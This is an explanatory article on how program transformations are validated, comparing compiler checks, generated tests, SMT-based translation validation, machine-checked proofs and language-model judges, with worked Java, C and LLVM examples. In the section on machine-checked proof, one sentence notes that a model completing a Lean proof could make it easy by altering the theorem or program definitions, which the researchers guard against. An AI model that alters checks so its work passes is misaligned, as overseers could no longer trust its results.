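# Executable checks and language-model judgement as validators of program transformations

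## What does it mean to validate a program transformation?

A program transformation rewrites a program into another version. A person, a compiler, a menu command in a programming editor or an AI system can make one, and it may change one line or every file. Validating the transformation means deciding whether the new code still does what it should. A validator takes the two versions and accepts the change, rejects it or gives no verdict. Some validators use executable evidence, meaning a result that a machine can reproduce, such as a compiler error, a test outcome, a solver's example of an input that makes the versions behave differently, or a machine-checked proof. Others are model judges, which are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that read both versions and state whether the change is correct.

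Program transformations have different purposes. A refactoring, such as renaming a method or moving it to another class, restructures code to make it easier to work with and should not change its observable behaviour. A compiler optimisation makes code faster or smaller. For example, if `x` is a signed integer, a C compiler may replace the comparison `x + 1 > x` with the constant "true". A translation rewrites a program in another language, such as from C to Rust, where a plain C array often becomes a `Vec`, Rust's growable list. A patch changes what a program does, usually to fix a reported fault.

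### A method that moves and changes its result

Refactoring has the simplest standard of the four, since nothing a user can observe should change. Even so, refactoring tools make mistakes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) describes a fault in the Push Down Method command of Eclipse, a Java editor. The command moves a method from a class into one of its subclasses. A subclass inherits its parent's methods and can override them with its own versions. The keyword `super` makes a call use the parent's version.

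```java
// Before
class A { public int k() { return 10; } }

class B extends A {
    public int k() { return 20; }
    public int m() { return super.k(); }   // runs A.k
}

class C extends B {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        System.out.println(new C().m());   // prints 10
    }
}
```

A developer asks Eclipse to push `m` down from B to C. Class A stays as it was, and the other two become:

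```java
// After
class B extends A {
    public int k() { return 20; }
}

class C extends B {
    public int m() { return super.k();  }  // runs B.k
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        System.out.println(new C().m());   // prints 20
    }
}
```

The line that defines `m` is the same in both versions, but Java works out the meaning of `super` from the class that contains the call. In B it refers to A, whose `k` returns 10, and in C it refers to B, whose `k` returns 20. The code still compiles because `B.k` exists and has the right type. Eclipse could not have preserved the behaviour by editing that one call, since Java has no expression for a class's grandparent. It would have had to refuse the move or leave a helper method in B.

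A one-line test that asserts `new C().m()` equals 10 exposes the fault, because it passes on the old version and fails on the new one. A test suite that never calls `m` misses it. A user reported the same fault in NetBeans, another Java editor. Gligoric and colleagues, whose work Gheyi and colleagues cite, applied refactorings to five large open-source Java projects and found 77 bugs in Eclipse, many of which resembled this one.

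### What counts as correct

The weakest standard in common use is compilation validity, which requires the new version to compile if the old one does. The Eclipse change meets this standard, but another Push Down fault, reported against a 2013 build of NetBeans, violates it. In that report, a class contains the call `super.method()`, and the user pushes `method` down from the parent into that same class. The parent no longer has a `method`, so the compiler rejects the call.

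Behaviour preservation is a stricter requirement. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines it from the standpoint of a client, which is any code that uses the program from outside. The same client code, run unchanged against both versions, must get the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state. The program's internal structure may change. A fault in the editor IntelliJ IDEA violated this requirement by introducing an exception. The original program read the first element of an empty array only if a condition held, and the condition was false, so it printed "ok". IntelliJ moved the whole conditional into a new method and passed the array element as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the new version read the element regardless of the condition and crashed.

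Whether a transformation counts as valid depends heavily on which clients are considered. In their prompt for model judges, Gheyi and colleagues restrict the comparison to public methods that have the same signature in both versions. When Push Down Method moves `m` from B to C, a client that calls `m` on a plain B object no longer compiles, even if the tool handles `super` correctly. If every existing client must keep working, almost any use of the command on a public method is therefore faulty. Under the prompt's rule, `B.m` is excluded from the comparison, and only the result of calling `m` on a C object matters. The 2026 paper lists removed public members and changes of visibility among the points on which reasonable people disagree about preservation.

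In the same study, a judge applied a wider criterion than the authors intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assessed fifty correct refactorings and rejected two, supporting each rejection with a test that used reflection, a Java facility that lets a program look up its own fields by name. The tests did detect a difference, but almost any renaming is visible through reflection, so a criterion that admits it allows very little refactoring.

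Clients can also be outside the code that a developer is looking at. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) describes a programmer who moves a method from a class `Source` to a class `Target`, unaware that a subclass of `Target` already has a method with the same signature. The subclass's method now accidentally overrides the moved one. This changes the behaviour of code that passes in instances of the subclass, but not of code that uses only plain `Target` objects. Whether the move is correct therefore depends on whether anyone uses the subclass in that way, now or later.

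A correct optimisation can change a program's behaviour, so equality of behaviour is the wrong standard for validating one. The C language attaches no meaning to certain operations, such as signed integer overflow, and a program that performs one has undefined behaviour. When `x` is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit signed integer, the earlier comparison `x + 1 > x` is false on ordinary hardware because the addition wraps round to a large negative number, while the optimised code gives true. The optimisation is still legal because C places no requirement on what happens after an overflow. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give such permitted changes of meaning as their reason for building their validator, Alive2, around refinement instead of equivalence. Alive2 checks optimisations in LLVM, the compiler infrastructure used by the main Rust compiler and many C compilers. Lopes, Lee and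 colleagues (2021) add that a checker without support for undefined behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

Refinement means that the new version does only what the old one allowed. If Beh(P) is the set of all behaviours that a program P may show, then

Beh(new) ⊆ Beh(old).

Undefined behaviour puts every conceivable behaviour into the set for the old program, so on those inputs the new program may do anything. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell the relation out for LLVM, which also has a milder form of undefined behaviour called poison. Poison is a placeholder for a meaningless result, and it does harm only once the program relies on it, for instance to choose a branch. For each input there are three cases:

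- Where the old code has outright undefined behaviour, the new code is unconstrained.
- Where the old code returns poison, the new code may return anything, poison included, but may not introduce outright undefined behaviour.
- Where the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return that value, again without undefined behaviour.

If the old code never has undefined behaviour, the definition reduces to equality. Otherwise, a replacement can be a refinement even when its reverse is not. For example, replacing `x + 1 > x` with "true" is a refinement, but the reverse is not, because it introduces an overflow that the old code did not have.

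Translations from C have the same problem, and the choice of criterion has changed verdicts on them. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) ran an earlier validator, VERT, on the translations that their own tool had checked. VERT rejected 32 translations that they had proved correct, because it required equal outputs. In one of these, the C program had undefined behaviour and the Rust program stopped with an error, which refinement allows.

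One of the faults that Kim and colleagues found is wrong by either standard. The C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program copies three characters into an array of four. The Rust version computes the same truncated length but then loops over the entire string, runs past the end of the array and stops. Two other faults are more debatable. The C code allocates memory with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer when no memory is left, while the Rust code uses `vec!`, which halts the program. This is strictly a change in behaviour, but Rust programmers normally allocate memory this way, and Kim and colleagues note that both translations would be correct under a memory model in which allocation never fails.

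A patch is judged against a specification or a reported issue rather than against the old code, because the old code contains the fault. The patch has to change the reported behaviour and leave the rest alone. In September 2014, a NetBeans developer answered the report about `super.method()` with a change that makes the tool update `this` and `super` in the members it pushes down. A validator that required the new tool to produce the same output as the old one would reject this patch because of the intended change. Developers often write the required change down as tests. When Eclipse (2021) fixed a Push Down check that reported problems where there were none, the same commit added new tests for the command. But an issue seldom specifies the required change completely. The complaint in the NetBeans report was that the tool produced invalid code without a warning, so a patch that only added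 the warning might also have satisfied it. Whoever validates a patch therefore has to interpret the request before checking the code.

### Why no validator can settle every case

Even with the criterion fixed, no procedure can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave alike. The argument is short. Take any program R that prints nothing, and any input x, and consider a transformation that deletes a call whose result nobody uses:

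```text
old:  run R on x, then print "done"
new:  print "done"
```

If R finishes on x, both versions print "done". If R runs for ever, only the new version does. The deletion therefore preserves behaviour exactly when R halts on x, so a procedure that always judged such deletions correctly could also tell whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951 to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can always judge refinement either, as long as running for ever counts as a behaviour, because the new version refines the old one exactly when R halts on x.

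This rules out a method that works for all programs, but many particular pairs, and whole classes of them, can still be decided. Loop-free code that takes a few fixed-width integers has finitely many inputs, so a procedure can in principle decide every such case. In practice it may take too long, since two 64-bit integers already have 2¹²⁸ combinations. When Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 thirty correct optimisations of this kind, it validated twenty and ran out of time on ten.

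To reject a refactoring, a validator needs only one concrete input where the original and refactored versions differ in a way that matters. If both versions finish on that input, anyone can confirm the difference by running them. But to accept the refactoring, the validator needs grounds that cover every input, including those nobody has tried.

So a validator must restrict its scope, leave some cases undecided, or sometimes be wrong. Alive2 restricts its scope by unrolling loops a fixed number of times, so it misses faults that appear only in later iterations. The tool that Liao and colleagues built reached a verdict on 147 of 148 optimisations and left one undecided. A model judge usually gives a verdict on every case and is sometimes wrong, though it can abstain if its instructions allow it. In their 2026 paper, Gheyi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 only the changed lines of 44 refactorings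 in large projects, with little surrounding code, and it answered "unknown" for 18.

### Three ways to fail

| Failure | Verdict | The transformation is | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Accept | Faulty | The fault enters the program with a clean bill of health |
| False alarm | Reject | Correct | Developers lose a good change or spend time defending it |
| No verdict | None: the validator times out, cannot run or does not know | Correct or faulty | Someone has to decide by other means |

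The checks inside a refactoring tool are a simple validator, and Eclipse's have produced both false acceptances, such as letting `m` move to C, and false alarms. One false alarm came from an early version, when the programmer Joshua Kerievsky wanted to move a method `doQuery`, which had identical copies in two classes, up into their common parent. Eclipse warned that `doQuery` would lose access to another method it calls, although the parent already declared that method. Kerievsky reported the warning as a bug, and the developers later removed it.

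A validator is sound if it never accepts a faulty transformation, within its stated assumptions. A sound validator can still reject a correct transformation or fail to reach a verdict. Kim and colleagues' tool accepts a translation only with a machine-checked proof, which assumes, among other things, that the tool's descriptions of the C and Rust libraries are accurate. Of 519 translations, it proved 486 correct, gave no verdict on 7 and produced counterexamples for 26. Only 3 of those counterexamples were genuine. The other 23 were false alarms, because the tool compares the programs after compilation, when the C compiler has already given some undefined operations a definite result.

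Recall, the share of faulty transformations that a validator catches, only partly measures how well the validator works. A validator that rejects every transformation has perfect recall but is useless, and one that never returns a verdict makes no mistakes. A recall figure therefore means little without the numbers of false alarms and missing verdicts.

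## What do compilers, tests, solvers and proofs each establish?

Executable checks differ in how many of a program's possible runs they cover. A compiler inspects the code without running it, and a test suite covers only the inputs it contains. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, can cover every input at once, though usually only for a limited number of loop iterations. A proof can remove that limit. But solvers and proofs rely on a mathematical description of the programming language, which may be wrong, whereas tests run the real program.

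### Compiler checks and preconditions

The simplest check is to compile both versions with the same compiler, libraries and settings. If the old version compiles and the new one does not, the transformation is faulty, and the compiler's error message usually shows where. If both compile, the new version obeys the language's rules on names, types and access, but it may still behave differently from the old one.

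A single access modifier can determine whether the compiler catches a faulty renaming, as in an example from *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* by Soares, Gheyi and Massoni. Class A has a field `f` with the value 1. Its subclass B has a private field `n` with the value 2, and C, a subclass of B, reads `super.f`, which gives 1. A developer asks Eclipse to rename `n` to `f`. B's field now hides A's, so `super.f` in C refers to B's private field, and compilation fails with the message "The field B.f is not visible". If `n` had not been private, the renamed program would have compiled, and C would have read 2 instead of 1.

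A compiler catches most of the faulty refactorings that users report. For their 2026 paper, Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 such reports about Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, rebuilt each case and compiled it with Java 21. In 185 cases the new program failed to compile. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently from the original, and the researchers supplied one test for each that exposes the difference.

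A refactoring tool also checks preconditions before it edits anything, which its developers write by hand for each refactoring. Before pulling a method up into a parent class, for example, the tool checks that the parent has no conflicting method with the same signature. It makes the change if every precondition holds, and otherwise refuses or shows a warning. Passing establishes only that the code avoids the problems the developers foresaw. William Opdyke proposed preconditions for a number of refactorings in his 1992 doctoral thesis, but, as Soares and colleagues recount, Tokuda and Batory later showed that they were not sufficient to preserve behaviour. Some gaps remain for years because a precise condition is hard to state. For Rename Method, Eclipse's developers settled for a simple check that warns the user if another method in the class hierarchy has the same signature. The user then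 has to work out whether the change is safe.

A precondition can also be too strict. Eclipse's unnecessary warning about `doQuery`, the method that Kerievsky wanted to move, came from a rule that a moved method must keep access to every method it calls. The code looked roughly like this:

```java
abstract class Query {
    protected abstract SDQuery createQuery();
}

class QueryV1 extends Query {
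    public void doQuery() {
        SDQuery sd = createQuery();
        // run the query
    }
    protected SDQuery createQuery() { /* for database version 1 */ }
}

// QueryV2 has an identical doQuery and its own createQuery.
```

Moving `doQuery` up into `Query` is safe. The abstract declaration requires every concrete subclass to have a `createQuery`, and when `doQuery` calls it, Java runs the version belonging to the object on which `doQuery` was called. The rule was sensible, but Eclipse's implementation did not count an abstract declaration as access.

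Over-strict conditions are harder to find than missing ones because a refused change leaves no faulty program to test. Soares and others found them by applying the same refactoring to the same program in several tools. If one tool refused while another produced a result in which tests found no change of behaviour, they counted the refusal as over-strict. Using 42,774 small generated programs, they found 17 kinds of over-strict condition in Eclipse and 7 in JRRT, a research tool designed for correctness. Eclipse's developers evidently worry about the problem. Gheyi and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 2,559 assertions in Eclipse's test suite, 32% of which concerned valid refactorings that the tool might block.

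Adding a precondition is often the quickest way to fix a faulty refactoring, but it can block useful changes. Pull Up Field, for example, can hide a field in the same way as the renaming above. JRRT handles this by rewriting `super.f` as `((A)this).f`, which refers explicitly to A's field and keeps the behaviour, rather than by refusing all such moves. Its first version wrote `((A)super).f`, which is not valid Java.

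### Generated tests

To detect a change of behaviour in code that compiles, a validator can run both versions and compare the results. The project's own test suite is the obvious thing to run, but a refactoring tool may rewrite the tests along with the program. When a developer renames a method, the tool also renames the calls in the tests, so the old and new programs end up with different suites. Soares, Gheyi and Serey, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, avoid this with SafeRefactor, a tool for sequential Java programs that generates new tests and runs the same ones on both versions. It works as follows:

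1. Compile the new version. If that fails, report the errors and stop.
2. Find the methods that both versions have in common, with the same modifiers, return type, full name, parameter types and exceptions.
3. Give those methods to Randoop, a test generator, which strings together random constructor and method calls until a time limit, by default two seconds.
4. Run the tests on the old version and then on the new one.
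5. If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, report a change of behaviour and show the test.

In one example, class A has a method `k` that returns 1. Its subclass B overrides `k` to return 2, and also has a method `m` that returns `super.k()` and a method `test` that returns `m()`. A developer pulls `m` up into A. Because A has no parent with a `k`, Eclipse 3.7 changes `super.k()` to `this.k()`, which compiles. But on a B object, `this.k()` runs B's version, so `test` now returns 2 instead of 1. SafeRefactor finds three methods common to both versions of the program, `A.k`, `B.k` and `B.test`, and generates 78 tests for them in two seconds. 64 of the tests pass on the old version and fail on the new one. One of these creates a B object, calls `test` and expects 1.

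SafeRefactor never tests `m` directly, because `B.m` has become `A.m` and is no longer a common method. It detects the fault only because `test` calls `m`. Without `test`, it would have reported no change, even though outside code calling `m` on a B object would have got a different answer. *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2025) criticises SafeRefactor for testing only common methods directly. Soares and colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that a changed method is not part of the system's overall behaviour if no unchanged method calls it. That is reasonable for a complete application but less so for a library, whose callers are in other codebases.

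Even with this limit, generated tests have found faults that developers missed. Soares and colleagues ran SafeRefactor on refactorings of seven real Java programs, ranging from 3,000 to 100,000 lines. The developers had run their own test suites and believed that every change preserved behaviour. SafeRefactor found two compilation errors and a change of behaviour in the drawing framework JHotDraw.

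Soares and colleagues then used it to test the refactoring tools themselves. A second program, JDolly, generated all the small Java programs it could build from a few packages, classes, fields and methods, within constraints that the researchers set. They applied 29 refactoring implementations to these programs and checked 153,444 transformations. After grouping failures that seemed to have the same cause, they counted 120 bugs:

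| Tool | Bugs causing compilation errors | Bugs changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse 3.7 | 16 | 18 |
| NetBeans 7.0.1 | 29 | 22 |
| JRRT, first version | 11 | 13 |
| JRRT, second version | 1 | 10 |

More than half of these bugs change behaviour, compared with 41 of the 226 that users reported. The samples differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that users notice a compiler error at once and may never notice a wrong result. An earlier search by Daniel and colleagues is consistent with this. Their checks compared the text of programs instead of running them, and only one of the 21 bugs they found in Eclipse changed behaviour. Compilation errors also seem easier to eliminate. After JRRT's developers fixed 20 of the reported bugs, the next version had almost no compilation errors but still had ten bugs that changed behaviour.

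A test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one establishes that they behave differently, provided the program is deterministic. Whether the difference counts as a fault depends on the criterion. SafeRefactor assumes that a client may call any public method, but JRRT's developers considered only calls made by the program and its existing tests, so they rejected four of the reports.

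If all the tests pass, much less follows. Suppose the two versions differ on a fraction *e* of all inputs, and each test picks an input at random, independently of the others. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − *e*, so *n* tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the versions differ on one input in 10,000, then *e* = 0.0001, and a thousand random tests all miss the difference with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. If the versions differ only at the largest 32-bit integer, as `x + 1 > x` and `true` do when overflow wraps round, *e* is 1 in 2³², and even a billion random tests miss the difference about 79% of the time.

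Real generators do not choose inputs so evenly. Randoop draws numbers from a small pool of common values and builds new tests out of earlier ones. For many refactoring faults, the particular numbers hardly matter. In the Pull Up example, 64 of 78 tests exposed the fault, so a handful would have been enough, but if no test had reached `m`, running more like them would not have helped. Reaching the affected code can be difficult even in tiny programs. Most of the programs refactored with Eclipse's Rename Class had fewer than 15 lines, yet SafeRefactor's tests executed on average only 54% of their statements, partly because methods of a renamed class no longer count as common to both versions. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Randoop and another generator, EvoSuite, missed more than half of the refactoring bugs examined.

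The hardware design benchmark *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison between tests and a more exhaustive check. The researchers removed one module at a time from real chip designs and had language models write the missing module. For three models, 95% to 97% of the modules that compiled passed the designs' own tests. The researchers also used a solver to compare each new module with the original. The best of eleven models produced code that compiled in 86.8% of tasks, but the solver could prove only 23.4% equivalent to the original. Some of the rest may be correct, because a failure to prove equivalence does not show that two modules differ. Even so, the tests were weak, since the median suite exercised about 67% of the design and contained a single assertion.

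### Comparing compiled code

Two versions of a program can have different source code but compile to the same machine instructions. A validator can check for this by compiling both with the same compiler and options and comparing the resulting files byte by byte. If the files match, the computer runs the same program in both cases, so the behaviour is the same on every input. The compiler does not need to be correct, because any error it made is in both files.

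A mismatch establishes very little, since many correct changes alter the compiled file. A compiled Java file, for example, contains method names, so renaming a method changes the file. This check can therefore only accept a transformation, unlike testing, which can reject one but not conclusively accept it. It suits small changes such as adding comments, changing the layout or renaming local variables. Even then, the developer has to switch off debugging information, which includes line numbers, and keep build times and folder names out of the file. In C, the `assert` macro inserts its own line number into the program, so adding a comment line above it causes a mismatch.

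Comparing compiled code can also reveal a difference that isn't visible in the source. In the Push Down example, the source of `m` stays the same, but its compiled call includes the class name and changes from `A.k` to `B.k` after the move. Even a correct move would have changed the compiled files, so the mismatch alone would not have shown that this one was wrong, but a person reading the compiled code could see the fault.

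Optimisation makes matches more likely, because an optimiser often reduces different expressions to the same instructions. It typically compiles `x * 2` and `x + x` identically. But a match then depends more heavily on the compiler's settings. With optimisation on, common C compilers turn `x + 1 > x` into "true", so the files match whether a developer replaces `x + 1 > x` with "true" or "true" with `x + 1 > x`. The second replacement is not a refinement, and under a setting that makes overflow wrap round, the new program gives a different answer for the largest integer. Matching files therefore establish that these two builds behave alike, but not that the programs would behave alike with another compiler, other options or another processor.

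Other validators simplify the old program themselves, applying rewriting rules until its text matches the new program's. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two such tools for LLVM, LLVM-MD and Peggy. Both can prove only equivalence, so they cannot accept an optimisation that refines the old program without being equivalent to it.

### Translation validation

Validators that reason about what programs mean, instead of running them or comparing their text, date back to work on translating control software in the 1990s. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman checked each translation from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C after the translator produced it, instead of proving the translator itself correct. Such a proof would have to be redone every time the translator changed, which discourages people from improving it.

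The validator has two parts. An analyser compares the SIGNAL program with the C program and, if they correspond, writes out a proof. A second program, simple enough for a person to inspect, then checks the proof, and the translation is accepted only if this check passes. If the analyser cannot establish the correspondence, it produces a counterexample, a run in which the C program behaves differently from the SIGNAL program.

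The two programs are hard to compare because SIGNAL changes all the variables together at each step, while the C version changes them one after another inside a loop. One example program reads a number, counts it down to 1 and then reads the next. Halfway through the loop in its C version, the variables match no state of the SIGNAL original. The validator therefore compares the programs only at one point near the end of each pass through the loop, where the values should agree again.

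Alive2 applies the same idea to LLVM's optimiser. It takes a function before and after optimisation and translates each into formulas that describe its result for an arbitrary input. For functions that make no arbitrary choices, the optimisation is correct if

for every input *I*: valid(*I*) ⇒ old(*I*) ⊒ new(*I*),

where ⊒ means "is refined by" and valid(*I*) stands for background facts, such as that two global variables never share an address. Alive2 negates this and asks the SMT solver Z3 to find an exception:

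is there an input *I* such that valid(*I*) holds and old(*I*) ⊒ new(*I*) does not?

If Z3 finds one, it is a counterexample, and if Z3 establishes that none exists, Alive2 accepts the optimisation.

Take the replacement of `x + 1 > x` with "true" for a 32-bit signed integer from a C program. An overflowing addition gives poison, which leaves the new code free to return anything, so the solver can ignore the one value that overflows, 2³¹ − 1. Leaving aside inputs that are themselves undefined, the question for the solver becomes

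is there an *x* such that *x* ≠ 2³¹ − 1 and not (*x* + 1 > *x*)?

No such *x* exists, so the replacement is correct in C. Java defines overflowing addition to wrap round to a negative number, so the formula for Java omits the condition *x* ≠ 2³¹ − 1. The solver then finds *x* = 2,147,483,647, for which the old comparison is false, so the replacement is faulty in Java. The solver gives the right answer only if the formula follows the rules of the language the program is written in.

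The solver typically converts the arithmetic into a circuit of and, or and not operations on the 32 bits of *x*. When it finds that the values of a few bits already lead to a contradiction, it rules out every value of *x* that contains them, so it does not have to try all four billion one by one. This works well for additions and comparisons, but Liao and colleagues report that division, wide numbers and long sequences of instructions can make Alive2 run out of time. The problem also gets harder when a program can make arbitrary choices, such as picking any value for an uninitialised variable. The solver then has to look for an output that the new version can produce under some choice and the old version cannot produce under any.

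One of the two limits on an acceptance from Alive2 is the width of the numbers. Alive2 checks an optimisation for a particular width, such as 32 bits, and the result may not hold for another. For example, replacing `x + 256` with `x` is correct for 8-bit numbers, where addition wraps round at 256, but wrong for 16-bit numbers.

Alive2 also limits the number of loop iterations it checks. It copies the loop body a fixed number of times and does not check runs that would need more. Two copies are usually enough for an optimisation that does not change loops. But if the optimiser combines 32 iterations into one, Alive2 needs 64 copies of the old loop to cover two iterations of the new one.

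To see how much Alive2 missed in practice, Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 randomly chosen LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It caught 29. One of the seven misses involved an infinite loop, and another involved a loop that had to run about 65,000 times before the fault appeared. Alive2 missed the other five because it assumed that calling a function never changes the caller's local variables, which is false if the caller has passed on a variable's address.

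Alive2 also found new bugs in LLVM, mostly when run on programs from LLVM's own test suite, even though LLVM passed those tests. Many of the tests check only that the optimiser has produced the expected kind of code. Lopes and Regehr give the example of a test that looks for a shift instruction where there used to be a division, without checking that the result is the same. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on the suite's programs and found 121 apparent failures of refinement. Fifteen were due to errors in Alive2 or to tests that were meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, and the two groups had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared.

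A typical fault concerned the instruction `select x, y, false`, which returns *y* if *x* is true and "false" otherwise. LLVM sometimes replaced it with `x and y`. The two give the same result for ordinary values, but if *x* is false and *y* is poison, `select` ignores *y* and returns "false", whereas `and` returns poison. Testing all four combinations of true and false would have missed this.

Sometimes a rejection revealed a disagreement about the language rather than a simple mistake. LLVM's reference manual was vague about how `select` treats poison. Its description had at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Each part could be correct by its own reading while the compiler as a whole produced wrong code. The work on Alive2 led to eight changes to the manual.

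On ordinary software, Alive2 most often reached no verdict. When the database engine SQLite was compiled, the optimiser made about 12,200 changes, each being one function altered by one group of optimisations. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and 38 faulty. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200, and about 7,500 involved features that it did not support in 2021.

All these verdicts depend on the correctness of Alive2's 23,000 lines, the part of LLVM that reads in the code, and Z3. While developing Alive2, the researchers found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give a wrong answer. They and Z3's developers have since fixed nearly all the Z3 bugs they found, but a solver is a large program, and a user who sees only "unsatisfiable" cannot easily check that answer.

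### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, reduces the amount of software that a user has to trust. The user states a theorem and writes a proof, often with the help of automatic procedures. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof and rejects it if it is invalid, so the user does not have to trust the automatic procedures.

Proofs also avoid the bounds of Alive2. A proof can cover loops of any length by showing that the two versions agree before the first iteration and that, whenever they agree after some number of iterations, they also agree after one more. It can cover numbers of any width by treating the width as unknown. But a failed attempt at a proof establishes nothing, since the theorem may be true but hard to prove. Rejecting a transformation requires a proof that a particular input is a counterexample.

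The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, describes how he and his colleagues wrote most of it in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Its central theorem covers every source program S, every compiled program C and every behaviour B other than "going wrong", which means performing an undefined operation such as reading beyond the end of an array:

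if the compiler turns S into C, and S behaves as B, then C behaves as B.

A behaviour here consists of the program's input and output operations and whether it finishes or runs for ever, so the theorem guarantees nothing about speed. The theorem also allows the compiler to stop with an error. Leroy points out that even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. According to its manual, though, CompCert accepts almost all of standard C, and on 64-bit ARM processors its compiled programs run at about 90% of the speed of those from the widely used GCC compiler at its first level of optimisation.

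The compiler that Leroy describes works in 14 passes, each of which makes a limited change to the program. The researchers proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, and together these theorems show that the 14 passes in sequence preserve it too. For any pass, they could either prove the pass itself correct or let unproved code perform it and then check the result with a validator that they had proved correct. The second method, translation validation with a sound validator, gives the same assurance as a proof of the pass and can be much less work, because checking a solution is often simpler than finding one.

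A machine-checked proof still leaves several things to trust:

- **The theorem and its definitions.** CompCert's proof is about a mathematical description of C and of the processor's instructions. If the description of an instruction is wrong, compiled programs can misbehave although the proof is valid. The description also settles questions that the C standard leaves open. It gives signed overflow a definite result, for example, so replacing `x + 1 > x` with "true" would violate CompCert's theorem, although the standard allows it.
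- **Software outside the proof.** In the 2009 version, the proof did not cover the part that reads C source files, or the assembler and linker that turn CompCert's output into a runnable file. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, add some of the techniques by which CompCert calls external algorithms.
- **The kernel and the axioms.** A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and so could an extra axiom that contradicts the others.

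Whoever accepts a proof must also check that it is complete and proves the intended theorem. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing step and lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. When Liao and colleagues have a language model complete a proof that an optimisation is correct, they accept the proof only if it passes the kernel's check, contains no such placeholders and uses only Lean's standard axioms. They also require that the theorem and the definitions of the two programs remain unchanged, because the model could otherwise make the proof easy by changing what the program is supposed to do.

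None of the refactoring tools discussed here has a correctness proof like CompCert's. Researchers have proved sets of refactoring rules correct for simplified object-oriented languages, but according to Soares and colleagues, these proofs omit Java features such as overloading and field hiding. Field hiding caused the fault in the renaming example, and overloading caused another that Soares and colleagues found in Eclipse. Class A had a method `k(long)` that returned 10, and its subclass B had a method `k(int)` that returned 20. After Eclipse moved B's method into A, the unchanged call `new A().k(2)` returned 20 instead of 10, because Java now chose `k(int)` as the closer match for the argument.

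## How does a language model judge a transformation, and where does it go wrong?

To use a language model as a judge, a developer puts both versions of the program into a prompt, states what counts as a correct change and asks for a verdict. This requires no compiler, test suite or mathematical description of the language, and the code can be incomplete. But the model does not run the programs, so its verdict depends on how well it can infer their behaviour from the text.

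### From two programs to a verdict

In their prompt for Java refactorings, Gheyi and colleagues give the model the full program before and after the change and ask whether the new program compiles and whether the public methods shared by both versions still behave the same. The model must answer "yes", "no" because of a compilation error or "no" because of a behaviour change, and justify the answer in one to four sentences. If it reports a behaviour change, it must also write a test that gives different results on the two versions.

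The criterion must also specify how to treat small numerical differences. For example, adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to ignore such rounding errors when comparing programs for graphics processors. In *MLIRBench*, Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted two outputs as different if a single bit differed.

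A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, token *i* has probability

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is a setting known as the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are plausible and that "yes" scores higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the answer is "yes" about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, one early random choice can also send the rest of the reasoning in a different direction.

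The same judge can therefore accept a change on one run and reject it on the next. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini 900 pairs of programs three times each, and its verdicts differed between runs for 162 pairs (18%). Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation because the software always picks the most probable token, but the most probable verdict can still be wrong. When Gheyi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at zero, it recognised 24 of 41 behaviour changes, compared with 38 in their first run at the default setting.

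A language model judges a transformation without running the code. It may describe what each line does, but no interpreter corrects its mistakes. Any test it writes checks nothing until somebody runs it, and a "yes" verdict comes without a test.

A model can give the right verdict while getting the programs' behaviour wrong. Maganti and colleagues gave nine models 1,768 pairs of small programs in MLIR, a format that compilers use internally, together with the input values. The models had to predict each program's output and then say whether the two outputs matched, differed or could not be produced because of an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right label for 92.65% of pairs, the best result, but an automated grader gave its predicted outputs only 5.04 out of 10. The high label score also partly reflects the mix of pairs, since about 65% were equivalent and 19% contained deliberate errors.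 Of the 275 pairs that ran and gave different outputs, Gemini called 84 equivalent.

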